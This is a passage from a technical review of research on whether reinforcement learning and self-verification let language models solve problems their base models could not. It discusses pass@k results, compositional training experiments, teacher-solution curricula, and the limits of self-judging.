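Training the pre-trained network only on the rare digits improved its coverage at first, but with longer training it began to forget the common digits and coverage fell. The researchers had full control over what the network had seen before, which they do not have with a public language model. However, naming one of ten digits is very different from writing a long solution, so the experiment illustrates a possible mechanism but cannot show how strong it is in language models.

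They looked for the same pattern by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on subsets of a mathematics dataset. The table gives pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems did better than the other two methods on all three benchmarks. It also exceeded the base model on two of them, but by small margins (about one problem on MATH-500). The researchers had limited the hard set to problems that a fully trained model could solve. A system choosing its own training problems would not have the information needed to do this.

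When training on the hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on the problems that the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve some that it had solved before.

The study also found that reinforcement learning changes models little. It compared public models with a linear approximation, which predicts a trained model's outputs from its base model by assuming that small parameter changes have proportional effects. The approximation diverged from the real model by 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and by 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on worked solutions. The models differed in their data and training, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

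But small improvements at each step can add up over a long answer, as in the 20-digit sums. A trained model can therefore stay close to its base model by this measure and still solve questions that the base model could not solve in practice.

### How gains disappear in the total

Whether gains or losses dominate depends partly on how many questions the base model could already solve. Let R be the proportion of a benchmark within the base model's reach. If training gains a proportion g of the unsolved questions and loses a proportion l of the solved ones, reach changes by

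g(1 − R) − lR.

In the overtraining study, the base model solved 73 percent of the held-out problems. The trained model solved 14.3 percent of the problems the base model had missed but failed 21.4 percent of those it had solved, so the overall share solved fell by 11.7 percentage points. Because the base model had solved 2.7 times as many problems as it had missed, the rate of gain would have had to be 2.7 times the rate of loss to keep that share constant.

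If the same rates applied to a benchmark where the base model solved only 10 percent of the questions, reach would grow by about 10.7 points. The same kind of training could therefore seem to narrow a model's abilities on familiar mathematics and expand them on unfamiliar puzzles. The rates will differ between benchmarks in practice, but the results of Yue and colleagues and the ProRL results need not contradict each other. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* gives a similar explanation, which is that a model has little to forget on tasks that are new to it.

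For the import claim, the gains matter more than the total. A model that learns to solve a question it couldn't solve before has improved on that question, even if it forgets how to solve three others. The total matters more to someone who wants one model that can do everything its predecessor could.

### Changes inside the model

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-1B from one reinforcement learning run. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions to GSM8K problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity.

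Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faulty solution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the added 3, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Scores for two other kinds of mistake were equally flat. A separate probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

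Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model gives its answers but not how it represents errors. The result fits sharpening, although the first checkpoint comes from step 200 of reinforcement learning, so the study would miss any earlier change. Behavior also changed little during the run. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, or about three more problems out of 128. A model can also learn to combine steps in a new way without changing how it represents a mistake in one of them.

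### What is unknown about the largest models

Nearly all the language models in these studies have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR research stays within this range because larger runs cost too much. Leading AI companies have mostly not published their base checkpoints or the details of their reinforcement learning runs, so outside researchers cannot compare base and trained models for the strongest systems.

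It isn't clear which way the results would change. A stronger base model already solves more of a benchmark, so training can add fewer solved questions and lose more. The 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested gained and lost fewer questions than the smallest ones. But companies can train on harder tasks, for longer, and in settings where the model acts many times and sees the results. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that reinforcement learning might produce new abilities through larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment.

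Even a company that has all the checkpoints would have a limited budget for sampling. It can afford 8,192 attempts at a short mathematics question, but perhaps only a few dozen at a software task that takes hours of computation per attempt. After 30 failures in a row, the base model's success rate could still be almost 10 percent. It is therefore hardest to show that a base model could not already succeed on the tasks that matter most for forecasts of self-improvement.

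## Combining known skills and supplying missing ones

Small artificial tasks avoid some of this uncertainty. Researchers who invent the skills themselves know that no pre-training text contains them. They can teach a model each skill separately, withhold the combinations, and test whether reinforcement learning produces them.

### Learning to nest functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave meaningless names such as `func_16` to 25 short programs that change a string of letters. One removes the vowels, another adds the string's mirror image to its end, and another deletes repeated neighboring letters. Applied in that order, these three turn "tiger" into "tgr", then "tgrrgt", then "tgrgt". A problem that nests n programs is called Level n, so this example is Level 3.

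The training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read the code of a single function and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it had to remember what each function did from its name. They then divided the functions into two sets. In the second stage, the model practiced on nested functions from one set, seeing only their names and earning a reward for each correct output. The researchers then tested the model on nested functions from the other set, which it had seen only individually.

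Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on Level 3 and from 1 to 15 percent on Level 4. Practice on single functions brought Level 1 accuracy to about 90 percent, but Level 2 stayed below 25 percent and the higher levels near zero. Filtering, in which the model was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own correct Level 2 solutions, reached only 15 percent on Level 2 and never passed 2.6 percent on Level 3. Reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 64 percent on Level 2 and 27 percent on Level 3.

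The model's mistakes changed too. Before the second stage, more than half of its answers to Level 3 problems ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on Level 2, it no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was an error within a single function.

Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A copy of the model that had learned the basics of Countdown by imitation solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single and nested string functions, with no further Countdown practice, raised this to 35 percent. A copy that had the string training but hadn't learned the basics failed completely.

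On general benchmarks, base models tend to catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. In this study, the starting model caught up only at Levels 1 and 2, which it could already solve given enough attempts. At Level 5, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because they trained and tested on tasks the base model could already solve.

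The functions' definitions were outside information even in the strict sense, because the model could not have worked out what `func_16` does from anything it already knew. The nested results follow from those definitions, so a verdict on a nested problem supplied only computation, not outside information in that sense. Within its sampling budget, the model gained a skill that nobody had demonstrated to it.

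### When the first success never comes

Other experiments had less success in getting models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but mostly failed on problems that required both. This is consistent with what Yuan and colleagues found when they trained only on single functions.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues, and acknowledges the conflict. The researchers trained a model on chains of three to five algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the separate problems. When the model had first studied worked examples of two-problem chains, reinforcement learning brought a large improvement. The results may differ because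 of the length of the training problems. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes solved from the start, whereas a model that begins with chains of three to five may never earn a reward.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F, G and F to 48213 gives 82134, then 12134, then 21341. Each problem combines two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. The model earns a reward only if every intermediate string and the final answer are correct.

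Qu trained copies of three small language models in different ways. Some copies learned only F, and others learned F and G but never saw them combined. Other copies of each kind then studied 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two operations. Every copy then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 150 test problems solved in one attempt before and after reinforcement learning. The "after" figures are averages over three training runs.

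| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

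Models that knew both operations performed each almost perfectly on its own, but the two Qwen models never solved a problem that combined them, before or after reinforcement learning.

Gemma started with the same score of zero and rose to 47.6 percent. Qu later looked for the reason and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six just once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there is about a 64 percent chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail, so Gemma could easily score zero on the test and still produce some correct solutions for training to use. Qu gives no comparable count for the Qwen models, so the explanation is plausible but not confirmed.

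Under the strict definition of an import, whether the same worked examples count as one depends on what the model already knows. A model that knows only F can't work out what G does, because G is an arbitrary rule that Qu chose, so the examples give it new information. A model that knows both operations could in principle work out every example itself, so the examples save it a search. The saving was large, since 100 examples took Qwen3-1.7B from never succeeding to a 6.4 percent success rate, which reinforcement learning then raised to 45.2 percent.

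### Three starting points for training

The copies that learned only F fall in Qu's acquisition-limited regime because they lack one of the steps. Those that learned F and G separately are composition-limited, and mixed examples move them toward amplification.

Qu predicts that training in the amplification regime will greatly improve first attempts but add little when the model already gets many attempts. In the composition-limited regime, training that works should raise the success rate whether the model gets few attempts or many. If a composition-limited model produces complete solutions too rarely to earn rewards, it needs help such as worked combinations, easier problems or credit for partial progress.

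A further test can show where a model gets stuck. Researchers give it the first t steps of a correct solution and measure H(t), its chance of finishing correctly. The difference H(t) − H(0) is the gain from supplying those steps. A large gain suggests the model can carry out the later steps but has trouble getting to them.

In the experiment, only the rate of complete solutions clearly predicted success. Every copy that solved at least one test problem beforehand improved, and every copy that solved none stayed at zero, except Gemma, which had a few successes on the training problems. The score for separate steps was less informative because copies trained on G only within 300 mixed examples scored close to zero on G alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu concedes that the experiment does not show that testing the steps separately improves the prediction.

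Learning G separately still helped. After 300 mixed examples and reinforcement learning, the copies that had started with both operations solved 87 to 99 percent of the test problems, compared with 17 to 40 percent for those that had started with F alone. Teaching the parts probably made complete solutions more common, so reinforcement learning had more of them to reward.

### Easier problems as a foothold

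A model that never succeeds at a task may not need worked examples to learn it. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model receives a list of connections and must write out the path from the center to the tip of a named branch, which it never managed before training.

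They tried four reinforcement learning methods, three of them with features meant to help when rewards are scarce:

- a variant of GRPO that rewards only complete answers;
- VinePPO, which judges each step by sampling several completions from it;
- Progress Rewards, which also judges steps by completions but uses a second model to write them;
- a method that rewards at least one success among several attempts, to encourage variety.

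All four methods stayed at zero. VinePPO could not distinguish good steps from bad ones because every completion failed, whichever step it started from. For Progress Rewards, Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger second models, which could solve about 65 or 85 percent of the ten-branch problems. These gave many steps a nonzero score, but the model in training began to repeat characters and still solved no problems. The second models may have worked too differently from the model in training.

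The researchers then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes each. With the plain GRPO variant, the model learned to solve the ten-branch problems as well. A model trained only on the five-branch problems solved about 65 percent of the ten-branch ones.

Some easy problems didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection. Both strategies work on the easy problems but fail on the hard ones, so the average reward leveled off at about one half. When the training mixed all the sizes, the model learned to solve the hard problems too, so nobody had to know in advance which size would help.

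A short program can generate these networks in any size, and no training problem came with a worked solution. The outside help consisted of choosing the problem sizes. The next section considers whether a model can make such choices itself.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary mathematics problems. It joined existing problems in pairs, so the model needed the first answer to solve the second problem. Training on pairs also improved performance on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4 percent on these chains, compared with 40.3 percent after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 percent.

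How a solution's parts fit together also affects how easily a model learns it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed models as they learned to solve Countdown puzzles. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble with expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). They could still solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements that were new to them.

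In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that practiced skills separately could then combine some of them. The models wrote programs that simulate moving objects, and their training tasks covered rotating objects, moving boxes and gravity separately. On unseen combinations, the success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent. The study's explanation is that merging two pieces of simulation code doesn't require a new line of reasoning. The success rate stayed near zero on tasks with a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as special periodic paths.

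### Shortcuts that nobody taught

In most of these experiments, the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of text. Llama's training data, for example, included computer code with many nested function calls, so Yuan and colleagues may have strengthened an ability the model already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid it by training a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar.

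The grammar has 20 symbols and rules for replacing each symbol with a longer string. For example, "c" can become "ae" and "a" can become "bc". The model first learned from random sequences that applied one rule at a time, in either direction. It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol. The verifier checked the format and the final symbol, but not whether each replacement followed the rules.

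Every answer had to fit within 256 tokens. The problems had five levels of difficulty, and a model that applied one rule per step could stay within the limit only at the first level. Harder problems required shortcuts that combined rules into a single step. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so a model could save tokens by changing "bae" directly to "a". The first stage of training contained no such shortcuts.

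With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 10 of the 16 test problems at Difficulty 1, three at Difficulty 2, one at Difficulty 3 and none at the two highest levels. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those two levels within 16 attempts. Training never included those levels, but 60 percent of it was at Difficulty 1, which gave the model some problems it could already solve and learn from. The model first became better at single steps. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. By the end, most valid shortcuts reused ones that had appeared earlier in training.

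Filtering and imitation also produced shortcuts, but many of them were invalid. GRPO can discourage these because it uses failed attempts too. Suppose that n of G attempts succeed, and that some feature appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain the feature gives a total proportional to

k₊/n − k₋/(G − n),

which is the feature's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures. If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, the result is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it less common. Imitation copies the two successful answers in full, including the invalid shortcut. In this respect, a verifier's rejections affect what the model learns as well as its approvals.

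The order of the early training data mattered as much as its content. Valid shortcuts emerged when the initial sequences often contained several reductions in a row, but not reliably when Abdulsalam and colleagues scattered the reductions while keeping their overall share about the same. Both models had seen the same rules, so a list of the facts in their training data would not have predicted which one could learn the shortcuts.

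The base model's failures depend on the 256-token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the hardest problems by applying one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning added compressed procedures that follow from rules the model had already learned and let it do more with the same number of tokens.

A larger model gave similar results. Qwen3-4B first learned to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, and then received rewards only for correct final answers. Before this second stage, it rarely solved circuits that were too long for its output limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. It did this correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits, although no training problem had demonstrated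 or required that step.

### Adding a few dozen worked solutions

Cai and colleagues supply outside solutions to problems that a student model rarely or never solves. They give the student 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 mathematics problems and sort the problems by how many attempts it takes to get the first correct answer. A teacher model then writes solutions to a few of the hardest ones. The student trains on these solutions, then does ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit its current level. The cycle runs three times.

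The basic design provides 20 teacher solutions per round, but the actual number varied from 20 to 43, and each student received 60 to 103 over three rounds. On average across the five models and three benchmarks Cai and colleagues tested, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

The base models failed on 538 problems within 256 attempts, counting problems separately for each model. After training on the curriculum, they solved 226 of these. Since 350 problems were unsolved after training, the models must have lost 38 that they could solve before. Gains outnumbered losses by almost six to one, the reverse of the usual pattern for ordinary RLVR.

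Giving a model a few solutions could make its rare successes more common. If they raise its success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success rises from 0.16 percent to 15 percent. Reinforcement learning can then produce most of the improvement.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the teacher's solutions, because the curriculum also selected problems by difficulty and changed the selection after each round. Cai and colleagues did not test the curriculum without a teacher, or training on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Selection alone can probably help. In the overtraining study described in the previous section, a method that concentrated on unsolved problems raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME by 10 points without a teacher.

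Results also vary by model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR raised average pass@256 by 14.1 points and the curriculum raised it by 17.0, so the teacher and the selection together added only about three points. Ordinary RLVR did better on two of the three benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, much of the curriculum's advantage came from avoiding a decline, since ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 15.0 points while the curriculum raised it by 7.0.

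Some student models may have learned how to present an answer rather than how to find one. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on solutions from a strong reasoning model, solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8 percent. Such a low score suggests that the DeepSeek model often reached its output limit or put its answer in the wrong form. Every teacher solution was supposed to end with a marked final answer, so training on a few dozen of them could have corrected these problems without teaching the model any new mathematics.

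The students learned more than the particular solutions they saw. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 113 training problems that it could not solve in 256 attempts, and it learned to solve 77 of them. The teacher had written solutions to at most 60 such problems, so at least 17 became solvable without a teacher solution. The teacher's solutions therefore seem to have helped with other problems, either directly or by making further reinforcement learning possible.

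### Rediscovering a research method

AI research provides a less artificial test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method too late for it to appear in the training data of the first two models tested.

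Those models ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully match it.

The agents seem to have needed an idea from outside, but the newer models may also have been more capable in general, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The idea was also not strictly an import, because people had found it by reasoning and experiments, and the agents could run experiments too. They probably already knew its main components, distillation and reinforcement learning, since both are well documented. If so, their difficulty was closer to Qu's composition-limited regime than to the acquisition-limited one.

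The agents were searching for a method and did not train on their own results between attempts. A loop that trained on its results would have an advantage over the Qwen models that never combined F and G, because its score would be the size of an improvement rather than a pass or a fail. A method that achieved 15 percent of the target would score higher than one that achieved 2 percent. But each trial requires a training experiment, so even a useful signal could take a lot of compute to collect.

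## Models that check and teach themselves

In most of the experiments so far, the model had outside help, such as an answer key, a test suite or a teacher's solutions. The hardest test of the import claim, that any capability beyond a model's closure must come from outside, is a model that has to judge its own answers or write its own problems. Such models stop improving after a few rounds if they keep returning to the same questions. They have improved much further by moving on to slightly harder ones, though mostly in arithmetic and simple puzzles.

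### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own judgments only if the answers it accepts are better, on average, than the answers it writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers from a generator f. A verifier g gives each answer y a weight w(y), such as 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Let f_w be the generator after reweighting, so that its probability for y is proportional to f(y) × w(y). Then

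gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

When a model judges itself, f and g are the same model.

In their example, the question is how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Three of the model's five answers are correct, so its accuracy is 60 percent. When the model judges these answers, it accepts two of the three correct ones and one of the two wrong ones. Two of the three accepted answers, or 66.7 percent, are therefore correct, and the gap is 66.7 − 60 = 6.7 percentage points.

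For a single question, the definition simplifies to

gap = (E[wu] − E[w]E[u]) / E[w],

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over the model's answers. In the example, this is (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.6, or 0.067. The top of the fraction is the covariance of acceptance and correctness. It is positive whenever the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so even a poor judge can produce a gap.

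A model might judge answers better than it writes them for several reasons. It writes one token at a time, without knowing where a step will lead, but it can read the whole answer before judging it. Some problems, such as the knapsack problem, also take much less work to check than to solve. And many mistakes are random slips, which the model may notice on a second reading. None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality, because filtering only makes better use of information the model already has.

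If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when writing and checking an answer require the same knowledge. Song and colleagues tested this with trivia questions. Four Qwen-2 models answered between 7 and 41 percent of them correctly. The gap was still below one point for every model, apparently because a model that does not know a date cannot recognize the correct one either.

An easy check does not help if the model cannot carry it out. Checking a finished 4 × 4 sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from filtering their answers. The largest model solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17.0 points.

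Song and colleagues also repeated the process, training Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. For a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, as often happens with RLVR. The fall may have occurred because the model failed to recognize its rare correct answers and filtered them out along with the mistakes.

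### A predicted ceiling

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this leveling off with two equations. They compare a model's ordinary answers with the answers it selects from several attempts. To select one, the model scores its attempts, drops those with low scores and keeps the one it is least uncertain about per token. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, measured as the negative logarithm of their probability, and let U_v be its uncertainty about the selected ones. Lower values are better. Training on the selected answers then changes both:

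dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b), with G = U_s − U_v.

Time t is measured in passes through the training questions, and α, β, k and b are constants, with α larger than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), so the gap G shrinks exponentially toward b/k. The uncertainty of ordinary answers ends at

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − (α / (α − β)) × (G(0) − b/k).

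Suppose U_s starts at 10 and U_v at 6, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0. The initial gap is 4, so U_s falls by (0.3 / 0.2) × 4 = 6. Both end at 4, and the gap halves every 3.5 passes. If β were zero, U_s would end at 6, where U_v began. The model's ability to select good answers therefore limits how much it can improve, and it can improve further if that ability gets better during training.

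The equations closely fit the measured uncertainty of the model Phi-4-mini over ten passes, but an exponential curve with adjustable constants can fit many processes that level off. Training also lowers U_v directly, so uncertainty could fall even if the model were becoming more certain of wrong answers. Accuracy did rise, however, from 30 to 45 percent on competition mathematics problems.

The equations also imply, implausibly, that a model that begins with worse answers would finish with better ones. If U_s started at 12 instead of 10 in the example, it would end at 3 instead of 4. Sun and colleagues present the equations as a description of the training curves and leave the mechanism to later work.

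They also use the equations to predict the effect of a limited amount of outside data. In the theory, outside answers improve the selected answers, and the final result depends on how many outside answers are added but hardly on when. To test this, they replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, at the start of training, throughout, or near the end.

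On the mathematics problems, Phi-4-mini scored 45.1 percent without outside answers and 45.8 to 46.6 percent with them. Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.2 percent without them and 51.3 to 53.5 percent with them. On easier word problems, the outside answers made little difference or slightly lowered scores. Timing mattered little, as predicted. More importantly for the import claim, training without outside answers had already added 13 to 15 points on the mathematics problems, and the outside answers added only 1 to 3 more on average. But these figures come from the training problems, so they may overstate how much the models learned.

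### Self-judging compared with an answer key

Even strong models often fail to recognize their own correct answers. For *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain collected eight attempts from each model on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7 percent of the problems but selected a correct one on only 41.9 percent, a difference of 11 problems. Jain calculates that its judgments recovered 36 percent of the possible gain from having several attempts. This implies a success rate of about 35 percent without selection, so self-judging helped but missed most of the possible gain.

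A stronger verifier from another model family raised the score by 3.5 points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These are differences of just three and two problems, but Song and colleagues saw the same pattern on 1,320 school-level word problems. A Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters gained 4.7 points when it judged its own answers and 11.5 when a 72-billion-parameter model judged them. When a model with half a billion parameters judged the largest model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

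Jain calls the shortfall a structural ceiling on self-improvement with a single model. But the experiment measured only one round of selection, and training can change how well a model judges.

How a model judges its solutions also matters. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), Qwen3 models wrote eight solutions to each question and put every solution through three checks. In one, the model read only the solution, guessed the question and compared its guess with the real one. In another, it looked for factual or logical errors, and in the third, it judged whether the answer was correct. The model ran each check five times, and a single rejection was enough to discard the solution.

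Requiring 15 unanimous votes can turn a weak judge into a strict one. If each vote accepted a correct solution 95 percent of the time and a wrong one 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, 46 percent of the correct solutions would pass all 15 but only 0.5 percent of the wrong ones. But votes by the same model are not independent, because the model may accept the same mistake every time.

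After training on the accepted solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 59.3 to 69.3 percent on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3 to 46.0 percent on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The average gain was 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 when the model only judged whether each solution was correct. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while training on filtered ones improved it.

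Lee and Liang didn't check the training solutions against an answer key, but they still used some outside data. They took the questions from an existing collection and used separate test problems with known answers to decide which version of the model to keep. Their main results also cover only single attempts, so the gains could be sharpening, meaning that the model more often gives correct answers it could already produce.

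Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared training a model on its own judgments with training it on judgments from an answer key. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. The model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged them repeatedly, and training then made the accepted answers more probable than the rejected ones. In the comparison runs, the answer key judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles, each with two to eight people, that Gemma 3 4B solved.

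| Training | Own judgments | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8 | 53.3 |

In both comparisons, the model's own judgments produced about 62 percent of the gain that the answer key did. A larger model, with 12 billion parameters, did better when it revised its answers in response to its own criticism, improving from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for one round with the answer key. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, hardly improved from its own judgments.

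The answer key's advantage does not support the strict form of the import claim. A puzzle about three people has only eight possible solutions, and a short program can test them all. The key therefore supplied computation that the model did badly, not information that the puzzles lacked. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After a round of self-judged training, it accepted 31 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The training used only preferences between solutions, but it also made the model better at judging them.

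The training did not noticeably expand the set of puzzles the model could solve. Over three self-judged rounds on the smaller puzzles, its success rate on single attempts rose from 31.0 to 44.1 percent, but pass@32 rose only from 78.0 to 78.8, as one would expect from sharpening. Qi and colleagues do not report pass@32 for training with the answer key, so we cannot tell whether better verdicts would have expanded that set.

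The gains in these three rounds were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. MetaRSI-v1, which Tan and colleagues use to support the claim that loops create no capability, had similar gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. If each later gain for MetaRSI-v1 were 40 percent of the one before, all further rounds together would add only 0.8 points.

A model can still have a lot to learn from the same questions even when its gains are shrinking. After Gemma's first self-judged round on a set of puzzles, a second one raised its score from 40.7 to 43.3 percent. When the answer key judged the second round instead, the score rose to 53.2 percent. Gemma's own judgments were too poor to identify which answers to learn from.

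### Errors the verifier cannot see

A verifier that consistently makes the same mistakes could limit how much a model improves, however long the training loop runs. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), a cheap model answers every question and a stronger model checks the answers. The stronger model replaces the answers it rejects, and the cheap model then trains on the replacements. Suppose the cheap model is wrong 40 percent of the time and the stronger model accepts 30 percent of those wrong answers. Then 12 percent of all answers are wrong but pass the check. These answers are not replaced, so no training example corrects them.

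Rajput and colleagues argue that these errors remain in every round unless training on other questions happens to fix them. They tested this in a simulation with a simple classifier. The share of wrong answers that reached the user fell from 33 to 25 percent over eight rounds, while the verifier's own estimate of that share stayed below 5 percent. With a perfect verifier, no wrong answers reached the user.

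They could not confirm the result with language models, because training made their small models worse. In one run, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3 percent, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent. The experiment shows that a loop can get worse without its verifier detecting it, but it does not show that a successful loop would stop at a predictable error rate.

Their measurements before training also suggest that the problem could grow as models improve. The same verifier accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55 percent of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. The verifier in this experiment didn't change, whereas a model that judges itself may become a better judge as it learns, as Gemma did.

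### Teaching longer addition

A real model closely resembles the example model that adds 6-digit numbers but fails at 20 digits. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) first trained a small language model on solved sums of up to six digits. They then used their method, SECToR, to train it only on answers it had produced itself.

The model learned a fast way to add, which is to write the answer immediately, and a slow way, which is to add the last digits and reduce the problem to a shorter sum. After the initial training, it took slow steps almost perfectly on 7-digit sums, but its fast answers to them were poor.

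SECToR uses the slow way to produce training examples for the fast way. Suppose a model can add three digits quickly and needs the answer to 4721 + 3856:

1. The model adds 1 and 6 to get 7, which leaves 472 + 385. Its fast answer is 857, so the full answer is 8577.
2. It takes another slow step, adding 2 and 5 to get 7. This leaves 47 + 38, its fast answer is 85, and the full answer is again 8577.
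3. It collects several answers this way, normally five, and keeps the most common one.
4. It repeats the process for 3856 + 4721 and discards the example if the two results differ.

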